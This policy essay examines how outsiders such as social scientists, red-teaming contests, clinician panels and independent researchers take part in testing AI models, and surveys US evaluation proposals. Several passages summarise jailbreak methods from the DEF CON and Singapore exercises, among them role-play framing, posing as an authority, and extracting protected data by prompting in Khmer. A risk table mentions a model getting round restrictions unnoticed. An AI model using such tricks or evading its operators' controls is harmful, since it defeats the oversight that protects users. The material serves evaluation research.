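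Some techniques based on established theories of persuasion also did badly. Moral appeals and "deep canvassing", in which campaigners listen to voters and share personal experiences, worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. A panel of social scientists might have recommended watching for both techniques, so social scientists had to run the experiment as well as give advice.

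The researchers also checked 466,769 claims the models made and rated 81% of them as accurate. The most persuasive setups tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

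The number of factual claims a model made explained 44% of the variation in how persuasive the different arrangements were. Software can count claims without any participants, so an institute could use the counts to screen new models and reserve experiments with people for the models with high counts.

A follow-up showed the limits of that shortcut. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the setups that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, although it still raised the share by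 16.2 points.

An evaluator who defined persuasion as a change of opinion would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about which strategies make people act. The evidence is limited, since the researchers compared only 15 arrangements in one experiment and eight in the other. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any relationship hard to detect.

The researchers paid participants in all these experiments. Few voters would otherwise spend nine minutes debating housing policy with a chatbot, so the effects of a real campaign would probably be smaller. Signing a petition also takes much less commitment than changing a vote or refusing a vaccine. Researchers would have to study a real election to find out how persuasive AI affects it.

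### Whether to test only for catastrophes

Experiments like these take staff and money that an institute could spend on other dangers. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, as GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), named chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee.

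Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). His own progress report a year earlier had also included AI's effects on society. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Independent he was deeply concerned (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

The government had a reasonable case that an institute with limited staff should spend most of its time on tests that nobody else can carry out. Few organisations outside government have the secret knowledge needed to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Many universities can test for bias, and Reuel and colleagues found that they do so in detail. Nobody can undo a pandemic, whereas a company can correct a biased hiring tool after release, though not before it has harmed some applicants.

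That is a good reason to leave much of the testing for bias to others, provided that somebody pays them to do it. But social scientists are still needed, because several of the dangers on the government's own list depend on how people behave. *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks*, from CREST, a British centre for security research, applies Weidinger's three layers to national security for this reason. The table adds loss of control, which is not in Kyle's letter but is a main concern of the International AI Safety Report.

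| Risk | What a test of the model alone can show | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Whether its instructions are correct | Whether a beginner could follow them, and would do worse with only a search engine |
| Cyber-attacks | Whether it can break into a test network | Whether staff open a forged email or install a security update in time |
| Fraud | Whether it agrees to write a script for a scam | Whether victims believe the script and send money |
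| Loss of control | Whether it gets round restrictions in a simulation | Whether its operators notice and are willing to switch it off |

Human behaviour matters least when software carries out an entire attack by itself. Tests without human participants are best suited to such attacks, which may become more common as models work for longer without supervision.

Researchers worried about losing control of AI made an early case for studying people. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a 2019 paper by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, argued that developers who want to train AI to do what people want must first learn how people reason, including how emotion and bias affect their judgements, and that they can learn this only through experiments. For instance, if the people who rate a model's answers prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, training on their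 ratings will teach the model to sound confident.

Irving and Askell wanted this work to start without waiting for better AI. Safety researchers at the time often used video games and other simple tasks, but Irving and Askell expected some human problems to appear only in realistic conversations about people's values. In their announcement for OpenAI, they invited social scientists to apply for full-time research jobs. This request was narrower than the one civil society groups make today, because they wanted people who could run experiments. It would have offered little to an anthropologist or a trade union.

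The UK institute has not sharply separated security from social science either. The persuasion study came out ten months after the institute changed its name. In June 2026 the institute published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. It based the questions on how real users ask, in five languages.

Studies of people can also be smaller than the persuasion experiments, which needed tens of thousands of participants to compare many models and strategies. To test whether a new model's scam messages fool 60% of people when an older model's fool 50%, an institute would need about 390 people in each of two groups, by the usual statistical standards. Online recruitment companies can often find that many in a few days, although the institute would also need ethical approval and a way to make sure that nobody lost any money. Fraud would be a sensible place to start, because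 the harm from a scam message depends on whether people believe it.

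## How outsiders take part in testing

A university team that wanted to test a new model's scam messages on volunteers could start on the day the developer released the model, but would need the developer's permission to start earlier. The team's results would make little difference unless somebody with the power to change the model read them.

The table lists six routes into testing, from the least to the most influential, with the terms that usually apply.

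| Route | Who pays | What participants see | What they may publish | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening session | The host | No models | A summary, often without speakers' names | Nobody |
| Consortium | Members contribute staff, data or products | Draft methods and standards | What the agency allows | Nobody |
| Public red teaming | Governments, sponsors and companies | Models' answers, often under code names | What the organisers allow | Nobody |
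| Expert panel | The developer | Answers the developer wants judged | What the contract allows | Nobody, though staff asked for the advice |
| Research access | Governments, donors or the developer | Sometimes a model without safeguards | What the access agreement allows | Nobody, unless the agreement requires it |
| A say in what is tested or released | Governments or developers | Results, some of them secret | What secrecy rules allow | The developer |

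### A listening session in Princeton

On 13 September 2024, leaders and staff of the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, asked academics and civil society groups for advice on testing. Alondra Nelson moderated the meeting at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton. The centre's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) lists 15 participating organisations. Six were universities and none were trade unions. The rest included the National Fair Housing Alliance, which opposes housing discrimination.

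Participants wanted the US institute to study how people use models as well as the models themselves, and to bring in anthropologists and linguists. They warned that poor performance in some languages could make a model easier to trick. They also asked for a way to find out what developers had changed after a test, since a published score does not show whether anyone acted on it.

Some of their other suggestions, such as programmes on responsible minerals, were hard for a testing body to use. A list this broad makes it easy for officials to pick the parts they already agree with.

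Nobody tested a model at the session, so it produced no findings to compare with those of the institute's staff. The published summary records no reply from the institute, which the government renamed nine months later.

### The American consortium

A consortium gives organisations a continuing role. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced one for the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and more than 280 organisations joined. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, refocused it on measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI, and invited "technically capable organizations" to apply. NIST expected work to resume in earnest in August.

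NIST's member list, updated on 20 October 2026, has about 190 names. The total may be lower than before partly because existing members had to sign an amended agreement. Most members are companies, universities or technical institutes. A few are civil society groups, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, Black in AI and the World Privacy Forum, but none are trade unions. Six of the 15 organisations from the Princeton session are on the list.

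Members of NIST's consortium work in six groups on subjects such as draft testing standards, ways of labelling risks, and chemical and biological security. They can influence for years how others test AI, but membership doesn't give them early access to new models, because NIST does not evaluate commercial products through the consortium.

NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* set strict rules on publicity. Members may make only one approved statement about the consortium. They can repost NIST's announcements, but must send NIST articles such as op-eds for clearance before publication. These rules matter little to an engineer who wants to help write a standard, but a watchdog that thought a draft test was too weak would need NIST's permission to criticise it in a newspaper.

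Individuals cannot join, and a member organisation must name in its agreement everyone who contributes, even people who help only briefly. A patients' group that wanted to bring a nurse to a single meeting would have to amend its agreement first.

### Public red teaming

Red teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Developers have staff who do this, but in August 2023 three organisations held a public version at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described the event for the White House as the first public assessment of its kind.

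Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They exchanged more than 165,000 messages with the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The messages made up about 17,000 conversations, seven to eight per person, on 21 topics ranging from cyber security to human rights.

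OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' summary. Asking a model to play a role or write a story worked well. Participants could also get a model to agree with a false claim by sounding like an authority on the subject. The organisers concluded that ordinary users might do the same by accident, because people tell a chatbot about themselves and their opinions as they would in conversation.

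The organisers did not compare these results with the companies' own tests. They released the data to other researchers, but it did not show which company's model had produced each answer, so readers could not hold any company responsible for a failure. Employees of two of the companies, Cohere and Google, helped write the report, and partner organisations, including companies, reviewed it before publication.

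A later contest at DEF CON came closer to comparing outsiders' findings with the developer's own. Its organisers asked for flaws that were missing from a model's "model card", the developer's published description of the model's abilities and limitations. A successful entry therefore had to identify a flaw the developer hadn't published, although its staff might already have known about it. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* gives a winner's account of the contest.

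#### Testing in Asian languages

Singapore used red teaming to look for problems that computer specialists might not recognise. In November 2024 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, brought together 54 people from nine Asian countries to test four models for cultural stereotypes. IMDA worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that had helped organise the 2023 contest.

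IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the participants as experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. At least part of the Japanese group was more technical. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), its six members came from institutions including Japan's AI Safety Institute and the Japan Deep Learning Association.

The participants helped decide which biases to test for. At two online workshops in October, the organisers started with categories based on a common American bias test. Indian participants asked to add caste, which that test does not cover. Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in their country tends to work against the young.

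The organisers told participants to behave like ordinary users, not hackers. In one sample request, an office worker had heard that a new colleague might soon be pregnant, doubted whether the company should keep her, and asked for help raising this with the boss. In half a day of testing, participants flagged 2,209 answers, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 as biased. In December, another 308 people flagged 3,104 answers online, and annotators accepted 1,887.

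At the November event, 69% of the accepted answers came from prompts in regional languages, and 86% needed only one prompt. Neither figure measures how often the models failed. Participants may have written better prompts in their own languages. They also had good reason to look for quick successes, because they earned three points for succeeding with one prompt but only one point for succeeding with three. Some questions forced a model to choose between two groups, and it may have picked whichever was named first.

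IMDA does not report a comparison with the developers' own tests. Staff could plausibly have missed caste bias, for example, since a developer relying on the American test would not have looked for it. Annotation was the hardest part of the project because annotators disagreed about borderline cases and had too little time.

The second exercise tested whether apps built on AI models leak confidential data. More than 80 people from 14 countries took part. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes one participant who needed 58 techniques and over an hour to extract protected data from an app in English. In Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, the same app revealed the data as soon as the participant asked whether it knew any special words.

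One person's experience is weak evidence, and the participant may have learned something from whichever language they tested first. But according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, the full report also found weaker protection in regional languages, which supports the warning from the Princeton session.

#### Prizes and replies

Contests can attract far more effort than any institute could pay for by the hour. In spring 2025, the UK institute and the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest against 22 models. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded, and awarded $171,800 in prizes, less than $3 per success. Prizes attract people who are good at breaking systems, but a contest that pays only its winners is a poor way to recruit, for example, a care worker who cannot work evenings unpaid.

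None of these accounts mentions a requirement that developers fix the problems participants find. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI’s Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* calls for more openness about how companies act on such findings. An organiser could make this a condition for companies to take part, for instance by giving each one 60 days to publish a reply to the most serious findings.

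### Clinicians on an expert panel

A developer can also recruit specialists to judge answers that its own staff are not qualified to judge. OpenAI did this in 2025 for conversations with people in mental distress. In early September it planned to consult more than 90 physicians in 30 countries, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). By late October, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had taken part.

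OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how clinicians wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, analysed and rated different models' answers, and advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to compare an updated version of GPT-5 with older models.

| Subject of the conversations | Sample size | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o |
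|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% |

These figures compare the update with GPT-4o, an older model, rather than with the version of GPT-5 it replaced, so they don't show how much the update itself improved the answers. OpenAI's automated tests did compare the two versions of GPT-5, and the share of acceptable answers on suicide and self-harm rose from 77% to 91%. Clinicians from the same network had helped define a good answer, so these tests were not fully independent.

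The expert clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had answered by coin toss. This suggests that they shared a standard but often applied it differently. A company that consulted only one psychiatrist would have missed these disagreements.

OpenAI does not report whether clinicians found problems its staff had missed. The company chose the subjects, and the clinicians it consulted confirmed the choice. But it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard tests for its future models. This is the strongest case so far of a developer making a lasting change to what it measures while working with outside experts.

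In the announcement, OpenAI gives no details of the clinicians' pay and does not state whether they may publish their own conclusions. It also drew on research with users but describes no comparable panel of patients. A woman who came to believe during a manic episode that a chatbot was sending her secret messages could say which replies drew her in, and a psychiatrist reading the transcript might pick different ones.

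Some people have taken their complaints to court instead. According to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*, a California court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding. A court can order a company to hand over documents, which an advisory panel cannot do.

### Access for independent researchers

Independent researchers choose their own questions, so they can look for problems that nobody at the company has thought of. They need only an ordinary account to test a released model for bias, but they need much more access to find out what a model could do if someone misused it.

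In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute asks developers for a "helpful only" version of a model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off, and to talk to the developer's own evaluators before and during the tests. It asks for guarantees that the developer will not record its prompts, because a developer that knew them could prepare its next model for them.

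A government institute can negotiate such terms more easily than a university department. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit* counts university and civil society researchers among those who can assess AI systems. But it finds that outside assessors face persistent barriers to accessing models and documents, and that companies have too little incentive to share them.

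#### Secrecy

Developers sometimes have good reason to refuse outsiders access. A model without safeguards might explain how to make a weapon, and a leak about an unreleased product could help a competitor. The UK institute limits these risks by dividing its staff into named groups that see only what they need, and by using code names for companies and tests.

Many contributors to a study never need to see the dangerous material. For example, to test whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work that could lead to a biological weapon, evaluators can set a harmless task that requires similar skills and compare people who use the model with people who use only a search engine. A sociologist could decide whom to recruit and how to keep the two groups comparable, while a biologist with security clearance checks that the harmless task is a fair substitute.

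Secrecy is a weaker reason for excluding outsiders from tests of fraud, bias or emotional reliance. A scam message does harm when someone sends it to a victim, but researchers who read one learn little that criminals don't already know.

#### Legal risk

When researchers test a model without permission, bypassing its safeguards can breach the developer's terms of use, and the company may close their accounts or threaten to sue. If the model acts on real websites during the test, the researchers may also break laws against unauthorised access to computers.

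Contests reduce researchers' risk of being sued or suspended because developers agree to them in advance, as they did in Singapore. A developer could protect researchers outside contests by promising in writing not to sue or suspend anyone who follows published rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately first. This promise would matter most to small organisations, which cannot afford a lawyer to tell them whether a legal threat is serious.

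#### Money

An evaluator paid by the developer may soften an unwelcome result in the hope of winning another contract. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that evaluators have no financial ties to the company they assess, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that a developer could not choose the most lenient one.

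Outside evaluators need to be paid. Developers could contribute to a common fund, and a public body could choose the evaluators and pay them from it. This would suit academics and rights groups as well as specialist testing firms, because none of them would depend on a particular company's goodwill.

#### Disturbing material

People who test how a model answers someone planning suicide have to write messages as that person would and read the replies, perhaps hundreds of them. Someone testing for racist abuse may belong to the group the model insults. Most volunteers lack the training that psychiatrists have for some of this work.

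Organisers can warn testers about upsetting material beforehand, limit their hours, offer counselling and let them change subjects without losing pay. These protections are less effective in a contest, because a participant who takes a break falls behind. A paid panel is therefore better than a contest for the most upsetting subjects.

### Fitting a study into 30 days

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It provides for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to consider whether their release schedules allow for an access period of up to 30 days.

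The order is mainly about cyber security. It requires a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber attacks, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and it rules out reading the framework as a licensing requirement. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) names the Treasury and the National Security Agency among the agencies the order directs to act. A study of emotional reliance would therefore need a separate agreement with the developer, but 30 days is a useful guide to how long evaluators might get.

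Tests of the model alone can easily fit into that period. The AI Security Institute estimated that its automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. Its most thorough assessments, which can include studies of people, take several weeks.

The table gives a plan for a simple online experiment, such as comparing scam messages from two models. The times are assumptions for illustration.

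| Step | Starting from nothing | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Design and pilot | 14 days | Done beforehand |
| Ethics approval | 28 days | 1 day to confirm that the approved design still applies |
| Recruitment | 7 days | 2 days |
| Running the experiment | 7 days | 3 days |
| Analysis and report | 14 days | 7 days |
| Total | 70 days | 13 days |

A team that had prepared nothing before it received the model would finish 40 days too late. A prepared team would leave the developer 17 days to respond. If the developer changed the model within four days, the team could repeat the whole study and report on day 30.

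In Singapore's first exercise, the in-person testing took only half a day, although the workshops began on 22 October 2024 and the report came out in February 2025.

#### Preparing before the model arrives

An ethics committee could approve one design for a whole class of models and set limits, such as adult participants only and no real payments. It would need to review the design again only if a new model fell outside those limits, for example because it could phone people in a cloned voice. The UK institute already works similarly. Its researchers write and approve the experiment, and draft the report, before they start working with the model.

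Evaluators could also keep a standing panel of several thousand people who have given their details and agreed to be contacted about future studies. They could keep a smaller, separate panel of clinicians, teachers or benefit advisers who have already signed contracts and confidentiality agreements.

However, panel members may become too experienced. Someone who has taken part in several studies of scam messages will expect another and stop behaving like an ordinary victim. Organisers could invite each person to only one study on a given subject and replace part of the panel every year.

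The institute has also considered running most of its tests on a "proxy", a similar model that is available earlier. This would give evaluators more time, but similar models can have different effects on people. In the British persuasion experiments, a team that tested only the earlier version of GPT-4o would have underestimated the effect of the later one by more than a quarter.

The institute plans to run automated tests first and move on to slower ones only if the results are worrying. This saves money, but a model that makes few mistakes and words them convincingly could pass the automated stage and never be tested with human participants. For risks that depend on people's reactions, evaluators should run at least a small human study whatever the automated score.

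#### Testing after release

Some effects take months to appear, however well testers prepare. The persuasion researchers waited a month to see how much of a change in opinion lasted, and that wait alone would have used up the 30 days. It may take people even longer to become dependent on a chatbot or to stop seeing their friends.

The clinicians' work at OpenAI contributed to an update made after GPT-5's release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October. From real conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. No test before release could have produced that figure, but those users had been talking to the version that OpenAI then decided to improve.

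Before release, developers and evaluators could agree on what they will measure afterwards and which result would lead to a change. Without an agreement, a company that finds a problem in a popular product has a strong incentive to call the evidence inconclusive.

### Who would do the testing under current proposals

Several American proposals would require outside evaluation, but none of them, as published or reported, reserves a place for social scientists, unions or affected people.

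Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each developer bring in one or more "qualified" outside evaluators, who would publish their assessment of its safety tests and risk reports. It also calls for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have money and access. The framework is about catastrophic risks, and nobody has yet written the standards that would determine whether a team of psychologists could qualify.

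The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would let a new under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Continuing assessment would apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026), an opinion newsletter, reports that the bill sets conflict-of-interest rules for assessors and requires a yearly review of whether there are enough assessors. They would judge whether a company's plan keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low.

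Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a further outline on 30 November 2026. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would run compulsory tests. Independent evaluators would also work inside companies with access like that of employees, and the government could block a model it judged unsafe. Neither InfoCom's article nor Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) mentions a role for anyone outside government, the companies and the evaluators.

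Amodei also proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors. The 70-day study in the table would fit within a 90-day wait. But the wait applies to the company's internal use of the model, so evaluators would still need permission to show it to volunteers.

A 2025 Senate bill would cover a wider range of harms by making developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing. The incidents listed in the bill include serious erosion of civil liberties as well as loss of control, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would give the department a reason to seek people who know how to study civil liberties, whom it would have to find elsewhere.

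Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to judging models case by case. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, they wrote that companies might continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval", because nobody can yet reliably predict what a model will do. The objection applies equally to approval from psychologists and engineers. It is a reason for evaluators to publish what they did not test as well as what they did.

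Lawmakers could widen any of these proposals with small changes. A licence could require an assessor to employ or consult people trained to study human behaviour whenever a risk depends on how people behave. A public body could ask unions, patients' groups and researchers once a year which harms evaluators are missing, and reserve part of the testing budget for the harms they argue for most convincingly.

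Letting outside groups add a test is easier to justify than letting them block a release. If a nurses' union has a hospital chatbot tested for bad advice and the concern turns out to be unfounded, the test wastes some time and money. Blocking a model affects millions of people and may lead to a court case, so an authority that answers to voters should make that decision. The union could still have the right to see the test result and the developer's written reply before the model goes on sale.
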